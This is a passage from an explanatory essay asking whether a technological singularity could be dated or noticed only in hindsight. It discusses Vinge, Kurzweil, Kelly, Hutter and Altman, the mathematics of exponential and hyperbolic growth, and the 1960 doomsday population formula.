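# Whether a technological singularity could be recognised only in retrospect, and what "irreversible" technological growth would mean

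## What "singularity" means and which meanings could be dated

A technological singularity is a hypothetical change in which technology transforms human affairs faster than people can foresee or steer. Most writers on the subject expect machine intelligence to cause it, though some point to enhanced human brains or to technology in general. They agree less on what would mark it. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policy makers, lists disagreements over causes, consequences and timescale, and over whether a singularity is an event or a period. These disagreements matter because people would have to decide what counts as a singularity before they could recognise one as it happened or date it afterwards.

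### History of the idea

The word goes back to a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled it in a tribute published in 1958, the year after von Neumann died. Ulam wrote, without mentioning thinking machines, that von Neumann thought this progress was bringing humanity towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in the form people knew.

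In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended, but nobody did.

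The idea took its present shape in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), a paper that Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected technology to produce intelligence greater than human, which would then drive progress and create still greater intelligence at ever shorter intervals. He named four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and he remarked that von Neumann seemed to have had only ordinary progress in mind.

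The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the singularity in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he expected computing to improve exponentially until people merged with their machines, around 2045. His argument rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, whose steps Sandberg (2009) set out in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods, which people (or nature) use to create the next stage, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. As the process becomes more effective, it also attracts more resources, and the exponential rate itself rises. When one method, such as shrinking transistors, reaches its limit, another takes over.

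By then the word had spread well beyond these four. Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature, among them a crisis brought on by growing complexity and a shift to a new form of organisation, as when single cells joined into animals. Academic authors have looked for a common core, and Eden settled on acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique that builds on earlier work by Eden and his co-editors, divides a singularity hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Popular definitions often add that the growth would be irreversible. Anyone with the data can plot the quantity and its growth, but the discontinuity is harder to observe because it is a relation between what came before and what comes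 after.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name "singularity" to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity, and identifies the function in Kurzweil's case as the rate of progress. However, writers on the singularity often confuse exponential growth, which has no such point, with hyperbolic growth, which does.

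Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes equally long. Suppose that something starts at size 1 and doubles every twenty years:

| Doubling | Years it takes | Year in which it ends | Size reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Second | 20 | 40 | 4 |
| Third | 20 | 60 | 8 |
| Fourth | 20 | 80 | 16 |

Under hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises with the size already reached, so the doublings shorten. With the same start and the same first doubling:

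| Doubling | Years it takes | Year in which it ends | Size reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Second | 10 | 30 | 4 |
| Third | 5 | 35 | 8 |
| Fourth | 2.5 | 37.5 | 16 |

The next doublings take 1.25 years, then about seven and a half months, and so on. However many there are, they all fit into the two and a half years left before year 40. The formula behind the table is 40 divided by (40 minus the years elapsed), which is undefined at year 40.

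One equation covers both cases. Sandberg discusses models in which knowledge X grows as X′ = gX^φ, where X′ is the amount added per unit of time, g is a positive constant and φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps people find more. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is greater than 1, even slightly, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The second table uses φ = 2. The economist Michael Kremer's model of population illustrates how φ = 2 could arise. Larger populations contain more inventors, inventors build on existing technology, and better technology feeds a larger population, so the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size.

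Sandberg includes a literal infinity in his list of nine meanings, but remarks that few if any people find it plausible. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who interpret an infinity in a growth formula as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, after which another formula must apply. Vinge made a similar point in a later lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), saying that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, and that nothing has to become infinite there.

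A hyperbolic trend therefore yields a date, but only the date by which the trend must have broken down. An exponential trend yields no date. The one in the first table doubles once in every twenty-year period, so no period stands out, and anyone who names the year when growth became explosive has chosen a threshold. Kurzweil's exponential rate itself rises, but a curve of that kind is also finite at every date, so his 2045 must come from a level he chose.

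### Three senses of "only in retrospect"

The claim that people could recognise a singularity only in retrospect may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Late recognition means that evidence of an event existed at the time, but people noticed or accepted it only afterwards. For example, a doctor finds a tumour in October, then looks back at a scan from March and sees it there too. A second doctor might have caught it in March, and better instruments or more frequent scans would shorten the delay.

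On 23 May 1618, a group of Protestant nobles threw two royal governors and their secretary out of a window of Prague Castle, starting what historians call the Thirty Years' War. A shrewd witness might have expected fighting, but could not have known that this was the first day of the Thirty Years' War, because that depended on what happened over the next thirty years. Better instruments would not have let anyone recognise it sooner. People can forecast how long a war will last, but even a correct forecast is still a forecast when they make it.

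Middle age is a different case because it begins gradually, so its start has a date only if people agree on a rule for choosing one. A woman of sixty may look back and say it started at forty-five, while her brother says forty, without either having overlooked anything. If they had agreed on forty-five beforehand, they could have marked the start on the birthday itself, without hindsight. But people tend to choose the rule after they have seen the whole change, which is why dates set by convention often look like discoveries made in hindsight.

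The same machine can fall into more than one of these categories. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make. Its builders might establish by tests, within days, that it surpassed every human expert, but they could only learn by waiting that it was the last invention anybody needed.

### What would mark each version

The answer may therefore depend on the definition as well as the sense, so the definitions need to be considered separately. The most useful sorting of them came from an exchange organised by the economist Robin Hanson in 1998. According to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did so, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open argument followed on a mailing list.

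One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, separated three claims that Vinge had made together: that technological change would become extremely rapid, that superintelligence would appear, and that the future beyond that point was unpredictable. Bostrom could not tell which of them belonged to Vinge's definition. If the first two came true and the third did not, we could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was partly mistaken about it. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, and it is, but the date of the singularity depends on the answer.

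Statisticians or engineers who keep a long series of figures could date *very rapid change* by observing a growth rate above a stated level. They would first need to agree on the quantity and the level. Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, observed that enthusiasts had watched population until it slowed down, then energy use until that slowed too, then expansion into space, which they dropped for computer memory and speed before it had time to slow. The commentators also had different levels in mind. Bostrom thought that advanced nanotechnology without superintelligence would bring very fast progress but no singularity, since factories would take several years to adopt it for most goods. Max More, a philosopher, expected improvements in intelligence to take years, decades or even centuries, and proposed calling that a surge. Any date for rapid change is set by convention, at least until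 people fix the quantity and the level in advance. After that, how soon they can date the change depends on how quickly the figures come in.

*Superintelligence* seems easier to date, since a machine either outperforms the ablest people or does not. Its developers would be the first people able to observe it, followed by outsiders with access to the machine. Even the developers might be slow to notice. Vinge thought that the triggering event would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers, and imagined them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters. If a system already had the ability but nobody had yet run the right test, superintelligence would be recognised only after it had arrived. The word "all" in Good's definition also makes dating harder. A machine could surpass every mathematician years before it surpassed every negotiator, so people would have to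 agree on how many fields are enough, and the date would again depend on convention.

Forecasters could recognise *unpredictability* from failed forecasts, but only after a delay. A ten-year forecast made in 2030 cannot fail before 2040 unless events rule it out earlier. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested in the same discussion that a future is predictable so long as people have grounds for giving some outcomes a higher probability than others. By that standard, forecasters could measure a decline in their own performance as the target dates passed. Bostrom pointed out that the full claim is stronger, because it denies that anybody could have such knowledge. A run of failures could not establish this, since someone with better methods might have known what these forecasters did not.

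Sandberg took part as well, eleven years before his survey, and the writer Damien Broderick reported in his comment that Sandberg had distinguished three versions. Sandberg called one of them the Wall, or prediction horizon. It is a date after which people cannot understand or foresee much of what happens, which is close to Bostrom's unpredictability. The Wall is hard to date because its position depends on who is looking and when. If people can always see about twenty years ahead, it is always twenty years away. Chislenko thought that most people had already reached it.

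The Transcension is the version in which people become more than human by enhancing their minds or transferring them to computers. Enhanced people would be best placed to report it, and unenhanced people could observe what the others were able to do. A sudden transfer of minds would have a clear date, but gradual enhancement would not. Vinge believed that in most cases the people who developed tools for enhancing the mind did not recognise them as such. In 1993, he thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

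In the last meaning, the Inflexion Point, technology follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down. Sandberg gives the standard equation, X′ = r(K − X)X, in which X is what people know, K is the most that can ever be known and r is a constant. Yearly growth is proportional to X times K − X, which is what people have still to learn. These two quantities add up to K, so their product is largest when they are equal and people know exactly half. If K is 100, the product is 900 when X is 10, 2,500 when X is 50, and 2,400 when X is 60. Analysts who knew K in advance could announce the midpoint on the day. Since nobody knows K, they would have to wait for growth to fall, and when X is 60 it has fallen by only 4 per cent. Even a clear fall might mislead them if Kurzweil is right that a new method takes over when an old one reaches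 its limits, because the slowdown might be confined to one method.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, dismissed this version in a 2007 piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute because he saw nothing interesting about the moment apart from its definition. His larger complaint was that people mix different ideas of the singularity. He sorted singularity thinkers into three schools, which match Bostrom's claims fairly closely, and found that their modest versions support one another while their strong versions conflict. If technology follows smooth curves, people can predict when it will reach a given threshold. But somebody who extends today's curve for computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of minds better than ours, contradicts those who think such a future is unpredictable, as well as those who expect progress to go much faster once the new minds are doing the research. A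 date extrapolated from a smooth curve therefore can't be used for a singularity defined as a break in that curve.

People might agree on all the measurements and still dispute the date. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier ones in the growth of complexity. He and Vinge could agree about everything a superintelligent machine did but disagree on whether a singularity had taken place.

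Whether a singularity could be dated also depends on how long it takes. In his 2005 talk, Vinge contrasted a hard takeoff, which takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors, with a soft takeoff, which takes years and whose exact beginning and end might remain "a matter of debate". A hard takeoff could be dated to within a week under almost any definition. Vinge likened its onset to a natural disaster, so he evidently expected people to notice it. A soft takeoff could lead to the same superhuman intelligence, but its date might have to be chosen by convention.

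In *Singularity* (1998), his contribution to the 1998 mailing list, Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff, and a null case in which the singularity "doesn't happen (or is not recognizable)". A singularity that never happens is different from one that nobody can recognise, but the two may be equivalent for planning purposes, since neither gives anyone a day on which to act. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 conference said one version, in which people and their machines grow together into a kind of superorganism, had happened centuries ago. That claim is harder to refute than it sounds. Damien Sullivan argued on the same list that companies and markets already make things that no single mind can grasp, such as the Boeing 747, and Vinge himself said in 2005 that humanity as a whole was already a greater-than-human source of wisdom. If a large enough group of people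 counts as a superhuman intelligence, the date of the singularity is in the past, and historians would have to choose it.

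## Why people living through a singularity might not notice it

If humanity went through its singularity centuries ago, as the man in Vinge's audience claimed, everybody alive at the time missed it. Several writers argue that people could miss the next one too, based on the shape of growth curves, the viewpoint of participants, the difficulty of seeing a whole from inside it, and a comparison with black holes. Vinge thought nobody could miss the next one. Much of the disagreement depends on how fast and how large a change each writer has in mind.

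### Exponential curves have no bend

Most people who look at a chart of exponential growth see a long flat stretch and then a bend where the curve takes off. The bend comes from the way the chart is drawn. Let x(t) be the size at time t, x₀ the size at the start, g the growth rate and e the constant 2.718..., so that x(t) = x₀e^(gt). The size s years later is then

x(t + s) = x₀e^(g(t + s)) = e^(gs) · x(t)

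If a quantity grows exponentially at rate g, waiting s years multiplies its value at every time t by the same factor, e^(gs). Anyone who then rescales the vertical axis to fit the new maximum sees exactly the same curve as before.

Suppose something doubles every ten years and an analyst charts the last hundred. The curve stands at an eighth of its final height thirty years before the end, and at about 3 per cent fifty years before the end. To most people it would appear to take off about thirty years before the end, so an analyst working in 2000 would date the take-off to about 1970. An analyst working in 2050 would date it to about 2020, and on that chart the curve in 1970 would be at less than half a per cent of its final height. A mathematician could calculate where the drawn line bends most sharply, but that point depends on the chart's scale, because it always falls where the line's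 slope on paper is about 0.71. Drawing the same chart at half the height moves the point ten years to the right.

At every point on an exponential curve, people can look back on slow growth and ahead to an explosion. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his website The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly concludes that a singularity will always seem near. He expects the charts of the year 3006 to show one approaching, even if immortal beings and a global consciousness already exist by then. He reposted the essay in 2026 because many people still believed they were in a singularity, which he considers an illusion.

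Kelly's main exhibit was a chart by Kurzweil called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots major events in the history of life and technology by how long ago each happened and how much time passed before the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiples of time, and the events fall close to a straight line. Kurzweil had stopped the line thirty years before the present. When Kevin Drum of the *Washington Monthly* extended it to the present, the singularity seemed to be happening right then. Kelly added that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening in 1800.

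Kelly misreads the chart because he takes its straight line for exponential growth. An exponential gives a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. When both axes are logarithmic, a straight line means a power law, and here the gap between events is roughly proportional to the time remaining until the present. The gaps then have to shrink to zero at the present, whichever year that is, because the horizontal axis measures time back from it. Franklin's chart would have matched Kurzweil's only in part. Two centuries make no visible difference to an event a million years old, but Franklin would have needed new major events from his own time to keep the recent end of the line straight.

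Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension of the chart "utterly invalid". He would extend a straight line only if the time axis was linear, and only after checking that new technologies could continue the trend. He meant the chart to show that major events had come faster and faster, not to forecast. He agreed with Kelly that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, and that the singularity is not a discrete event, but he denied that this made the singularity an illusion. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, and then to 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 20, 40 and 80 million. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the growth in the second had far greater consequences.

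Kurzweil's argument is stronger than Kelly's. If a river rises by the same percentage every day, no day stands out in the figures, but people living behind a levee will remember the day the water came over the top. Kelly is right that people can't get a date from the shape of the curve, but they could get one from its level if they knew which level mattered. That may be hard to know in advance. Kurzweil chose his threshold of 10 million nodes in 2006, when he could already see what the internet had done.

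The proof also requires the growth rate, g, to stay constant. If g rises, as it does in hyperbolic growth, a later stretch of the curve is no longer an enlarged copy of an earlier one.

### Insiders and outsiders

People might also miss a singularity because they were speeding up along with it. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) imagines intelligent programs, some perhaps copies of human minds, living in a simulated world on ever more powerful computers. He calls these programs "insiders" and the ordinary people who watch at their usual speed "outsiders".

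If the extra computing power speeds up the insiders' minds and surroundings equally, they can't tell from the inside. When both run twice as fast, each thought takes half as long as before, but so does each tick of the clock. The insiders could detect the change only by observing the outside world, which would seem to slow down. At a thousandfold speed-up, one day outside would last nearly three years for them. If computing power grew hyperbolically, an endless future for the insiders would fit into a finite time outside, and they would see the rest of the universe come to a halt.

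The extra power might instead go into adding inhabitants. Hutter points out that each would then remain as intelligent as before. Their society might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but no individual would experience an explosion of intelligence.

Hutter considers two cases for outsiders. In one, an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into better and better computers. Outsiders could at first record what the insiders do and replay it in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. Eventually their recorders would be too slow, and they could measure only coarse physical properties of the machines. Hutter also expects the insiders' data to become unreadable, because insiders would have good reasons to compress it, if only to save memory. Perfectly compressed data look like random noise, since any remaining pattern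 would allow further compression. He doubts that outsiders would still connect what they saw with intelligence, and he asks in what sense an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one.

But his outsiders notice a lot before they reach that stage. They see machines build better machines at an increasing pace, thinking speed up, and perhaps intelligence rise for a while. In the outward explosion, where more and more matter turns into computers, they have to compete with the machines for resources and then flee, probably without success. It is hard to imagine anybody overlooking that. They can't recognise how far intelligence rises once it passes the range they can judge. Hutter, who calls his predictions speculative, therefore gives a reason why people might misunderstand the later stages of a singularity, but not why they might miss its start.

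People living through a singularity would be completely unaware of it only if everything sped up equally and they could observe nothing outside it, and neither is true of people today. Software has become much faster, but pregnancies and harvests take about as long as they did a century ago, so anyone can compare the two.

Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, reported a milder version of the idea from people who hope to enhance the human mind. They say that if we become smarter ourselves, the singularity might be no harder to follow than past technological revolutions. Vinge doubted that this would be safe if it happened abruptly. It would also leave out everybody who was not enhanced. That might not matter much to them, according to one of the comments on Vinge's singularity that Hanson collected in 1998, which suggests that if a fraction of humanity moved beyond view, the rest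 would "barely be aware". This is plausible as long as the fraction that leaves has no use for what the others own. Hutter's outward explosion describes what happens if it does.

### Whether a new level is visible from below

The argument Kelly considered most important is that a singularity is a shift to a new level of organisation, which people can see only after they have reached that level. From a neuron's viewpoint, he writes, the growth of a mind is a slow gathering of neurons, with no moment at which the mind appears. He thinks that language and writing also came too gradually for the people acquiring them to notice. He retells a friend's story about cavemen around a fire 100,000 years ago, in which one announces that they are all talking and the others don't understand what he means. The technology commentator Esther Dyson suggested to Kelly that a singularity is like waking up, because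 people understand what happened when they look back, but don't know while dreaming that they could wake.

Kelly illustrates his claim but gives hardly any argument for it. He writes that the campfire scene could never have happened "because singularities are not visible while they happen", which is the claim he set out to support. Elsewhere he says that perception of the new level must take place at the new level, but this only restates the claim. The comparison with neurons is weak because a neuron doesn't perceive anything, whereas people can perceive the larger things they are part of, as soldiers do an army.

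Language is a better example, but nobody knows what the first speakers noticed. If they noticed nothing, slow change would be enough to explain why. If language took a thousand generations to develop, children would have spoken almost exactly like their parents.

Kelly also wrote that a real shift to another level was coming, although the people inside it would not perceive it. He may have meant that he could predict the shift without perceiving it. But someone who can predict it from the lower level can also tell others what to look for.

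The atomic bomb was a large change that people noticed at once. Sixteen hours after an American aircraft dropped it on Hiroshima in August 1945, President Truman announced that his country had harnessed "the basic power of the universe". Most of the workers who had enriched the uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, learned only then what they had been making. Secrecy had kept them ignorant, and one radio broadcast was enough to end that. People recognised the event immediately, but nobody could know that August whether a nuclear war would follow.

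Kelly could fairly answer that a bomb is not a new level of organisation. A constitution comes closer to being one. The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 set out to turn thirteen states into a larger whole, and they knew it at the time. Kelly's claim is therefore false as a general rule about new levels, though it may be true of slow changes that nobody plans.

### The comparison with an event horizon

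An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and light that starts inside it never escapes. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, whether light escapes depends partly on what falls into the hole later. If a shell of matter is about to fall in, its mass will trap light that would otherwise have escaped, so the horizon starts to move outwards before the shell arrives. The horizon's position therefore depends on the whole future, and no instrument on a spaceship could detect the moment of crossing.

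A traveller could cross the horizon of a very large black hole without feeling anything. The blog post *The event horizon is near* objects that gravity would tear apart anyone who came close, but that is true only of small black holes. The danger comes from the difference between the pull on a traveller's feet and the pull on her head, which at the horizon is inversely proportional to the square of the hole's mass. For a person two metres tall, this difference is about 20 million times the Earth's gravity if the hole has the mass of ten suns. At the hole in the centre of our galaxy, which has the mass of about four million suns, it is roughly a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity. She would still reach the centre of that hole within about a minute of crossing the horizon.

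Kurzweil and Bostrom have both compared the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, but to make different points. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil used the comparison to say that people before the singularity have difficulty seeing past it, though they can reason about what lies there. Bostrom used it in 2026 to explain why people might not know they had crossed it. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he told Business Insider that someone who glides over the horizon is cut off from the rest of the universe forever, yet to that person "everything still seems the same as before".

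Sam Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, used it to announce that the crossing had taken place. Altman runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and he published the essay in June 2025, in the week before Fortune (2025) reported on it. "We are past the event horizon", he wrote, and "the takeoff has started". He thought that living through it would probably feel impressive but manageable, because people get used to each wonder and soon expect the next. When an AI system writes a beautiful paragraph, they are amazed, and then they wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He asked his readers to think back to 2020 and compare how "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded then with how the five years had actually felt. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities.)

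Altman also described progress as an exponential curve, which "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is correct. Something that doubles every year will be 32 times as large in five years and was a thirty-second of its present size five years ago. But the same is true in every other year, as Altman's "always" implies, so the appearance of the curve can't be evidence that people crossed any threshold in 2025. Altman would need some other reason for his announcement, and for his statement in July 2026, quoted by the University of Sydney (2026), that we are now "in the singularity".

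The comparison between a technological singularity and a black hole fails on the point that matters most for recognition, which is whether evidence can spread. Information cannot escape a black hole because nothing travels faster than light, but no comparable law stops evidence from spreading through a society. An engineer who sees a machine do something extraordinary can tell a colleague or a newspaper, and outsiders can often test the machine themselves. A black hole also hides its interior from people who stay outside. If humanity goes through a singularity together, nobody stays outside, and people who have gone through it can compare what they have seen.

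The comparison with a black hole's event horizon still partly holds if "singularity" means the loss of the last chance to turn back. Whether people lost that chance on a particular day may depend on what they do afterwards, just as the horizon's position depends on what falls in later. If so, they could not identify the day when it came, even with perfect communication.

Evidence can also be public without convincing people. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes how many people began to expect superintelligence sooner after METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported on the AI company Anthropic. He complains that they should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described the pace of their work. But AI companies have an interest in making their products sound powerful, so people were not foolish to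 wait for an outside report, even though this delayed their response.

### Vinge's view that it would be obvious

Vinge said in a video interview that a singularity would be so spectacular that "there wouldn't be any question" that it had happened. The Kurzweil Library's *When the Singularity happens, it will be 'very obvious'* (2011) reproduces the signs he gave. Things might begin to happen that no human could explain, or people might say that it had happened and prove able to outdo you at everything you do. He joked that if there had been no singularity by 2070, its believers would still be around, telling you that it had happened without your noticing.

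Anyone whose prediction of a singularity has failed can say that it happened unnoticed, so people who make this claim should be able to name something that would count against it. Vinge did so for his own prediction in 1993, when he wrote that if no singularity was coming, improvements in computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design work that further progress required.

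The second of his two signs of arrival is much stronger than the first, because anyone could test it by picking a task and competing. The first sign, a lack of explanations, can be a normal state of science. Physicists discovered superconductivity in 1911 and had no satisfactory theory of it until 1957.

The 1993 essay also lists signs that people should see beforehand. Machines would take over increasingly high-level work, leaving the truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite, until the long-predicted technological unemployment arrived. Radical ideas would become commonplace faster. When Vinge began writing science fiction in the 1960s, he could easily find ideas that would take decades to enter the general culture, but by 1993 the delay seemed closer to eighteen months. He admitted that he might be losing his imagination with age. Other creative people would find, as science-fiction writers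 already had, that their most careful extrapolations soon led to something unknowable. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

All of these signs could also appear during fast but ordinary progress, so Vinge's confidence that people would recognise the event must rest on how abrupt he expected the event itself to be. In a 2008 essay, quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he imagined a research group whose experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours. He based this partly on the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread across the internet in about ten minutes in 2003. The precedent is only partly relevant, because a worm copies itself onto existing computers, while a new factory has to be built.

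He also told the journalist Annalee Newitz that people would notice because the whole landscape would change, with mountains where there had been ocean. But in Gizmodo's *This Is What It Feels Like to Pass Through A Singularity*, Newitz suggested that people who had expected the mountains for long enough might not be struck by them. Her example was Edward Snowden's disclosure that the US government was spying on its citizens, to which many people responded that they already knew. These people had noticed the spying but weren't surprised by it, so the example supports Altman's point about habit better than the idea of a singularity that nobody notices.

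People might recognise a singularity too late to do much about it. In his 2005 talk, Vinge compared the warning signs of a hard takeoff to those of an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought that such an event might well be beyond any rational planning. The people caught in it would have no doubt about what was happening but very little time to respond.

### How fast and how large a change each writer assumes

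Kelly and Vinge disagree about what people would notice largely because they imagine different events.

| Writer | Speed | Size of the change | What people would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | A century or more | A new level of organisation above the individual | Ordinary life, somewhat faster |
| Kurzweil | Decades of steady doubling | By the 2040s, computers billions of times more powerful than a simulation of the brain requires | Large effects, but no single event |
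| Hutter | Accelerating until physical limits stop it | A society of programs that people can't comprehend | Insiders: normal progress. Outsiders: rising speed, then noise |
| Altman | Bit by bit, over years and decades | Superintelligence, in a world where people still "swim in lakes" | Wonders that soon become routine |
| Vinge | Hours to months | Comparable to the rise of humans among the animals | Something nobody could mistake |

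Bostrom's comparison does not depend on speed, because it concerns the loss of a way back, which could be invisible at any pace.

For people living through economic growth, its speed matters mainly in relation to a human life. Hutter quotes Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double in each era. Before farming it took 250,000 years, so the economy grew by about a hundredth of one per cent in fifty years of adult life. In the farming era it took 900 years, which comes to 4 per cent in fifty years, too little for a farmer to distinguish from the variation between good and bad harvests. Since the Industrial Revolution it has taken about fifteen years, which means tenfold growth in fifty years. Old people can see that change when they look back, but it feels normal to those who grew up with it. Hanson thought that machines more intelligent than people might reduce the doubling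 time to a month or even a week. At one doubling a month, the economy would grow tenfold in about a hundred days.

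## Dates predicted from growth curves

Hanson's doubling times get shorter from one era to the next. Several researchers have tried to describe this acceleration with a single hyperbolic equation, which gives a year in which the population or the economy becomes infinite. The most famous of these dates is 13 November 2026. World population stopped following the curve behind it about half a century before that date, but people who compared only population totals with the curve could not have been sure of this until around 2000.

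### From a growth rate to a date

Let x be the size of a population or an economy at time t, and suppose that it grows according to

dx/dt = a · x^(1 + b)

where a and b are positive constants. Dividing by x gives the growth rate, a · x^b, so b measures how strongly growth speeds up with size. (The φ in Sandberg's equation is 1 + b.) To find the size at a later time, collect everything involving x on one side:

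x^(−1 − b) dx = a dt

Then integrate from the starting time t₀, when the size is x₀:

1/x₀^b − 1/x^b = a · b · (t − t₀)

As x grows, 1/x^b shrinks towards zero. It gets there when the right-hand side has risen to 1/x₀^b, which happens at

T = t₀ + 1/(a · b · x₀^b)

The growth rate at the start is a · x₀^b, so the time left is 1/(b × the current growth rate). If b is 1 and a population is growing by 2 per cent a year, the time left is fifty years. If b is 0.5, it is a hundred years. Anyone who accepts the equation can therefore predict a date from b and the current growth rate alone, but a modest error in b can move that date by decades.

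When b is 1, the solution is x = 1/(a(T − t)), so the population is inversely proportional to the time remaining before T, and each doubling takes half the time remaining. If b is 0.55, each doubling takes about 32 per cent of the time remaining, but all the doublings still occur before T.

### The doomsday formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot applied this equation to the human population in *Doomsday*, published in *Science* in 1960. Researchers who study animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth, as when fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that people differ because they can communicate and join forces against nature. A larger population might then make everyone safer and more productive, so growth would speed up.

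They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and chose the curve with the smallest total squared error. It was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that each doubling takes almost exactly half the time remaining. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7 per cent, which is small for two thousand years that included several technological revolutions.

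The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and von Foerster and his co-authors chose Friday the 13th. It was also von Foerster's birthday, according to the university alumni association's magazine, UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), which calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek". They gave a margin of five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke, though thearithmetic behind the decade was serious. They predicted an infinite population only if growth continued as it had for two millennia, a condition that Science News left out of its headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

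The paper recommended reducing the average number of children per family to just over two. It said that people would always find the technology to feed themselves, so their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

To show that the date was reliable, von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the population figures of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. No event had yet tested any of these forecasts, so the calculation shows only that earlier parts of the curve point to roughly the same year as the whole curve. A trend can be consistent for a thousand years and then end, and forecasters could not have predicted the end from that consistency.

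### How the total hid the break

The table compares the formula with the United Nations' estimates from its 2024 revision. The growth rates are yearly averages since the row above.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Growth in the formula | Growth in the UN estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
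| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 7.0% | 1.2% |

On 7 October 2026, five weeks before doomsday, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people. The UN's projection for 2026 is 8.3 billion.

Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The formula requires the growth rate to rise every year, so the trend behind it had ended by about 1970. The population totals did not show this, because in 1975 they were 13 per cent above the formula's prediction, a bigger lead than in 1960. The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday.

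The total lagged because it includes all past growth. In the 1960s the population grew faster than the formula required and rose above the curve. From the mid-1970s it grew more slowly than required, but at first the difference was only about half a percentage point a year, so the population took some twenty years to fall back to the curve. Even in 2000 it was only 10 per cent below, not far outside the usual scatter of 7 per cent. By 2010 the gap was obvious, with the formula giving 10.9 billion against an actual 7.0 billion.

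A demographer who compared growth rates could have noticed the break about twenty years before one who compared totals. But people in the late 1960s were mostly worried about the total. In 1968, the year the growth rate peaked, Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, a bestseller that predicted mass famine.

### Later fits and their dates

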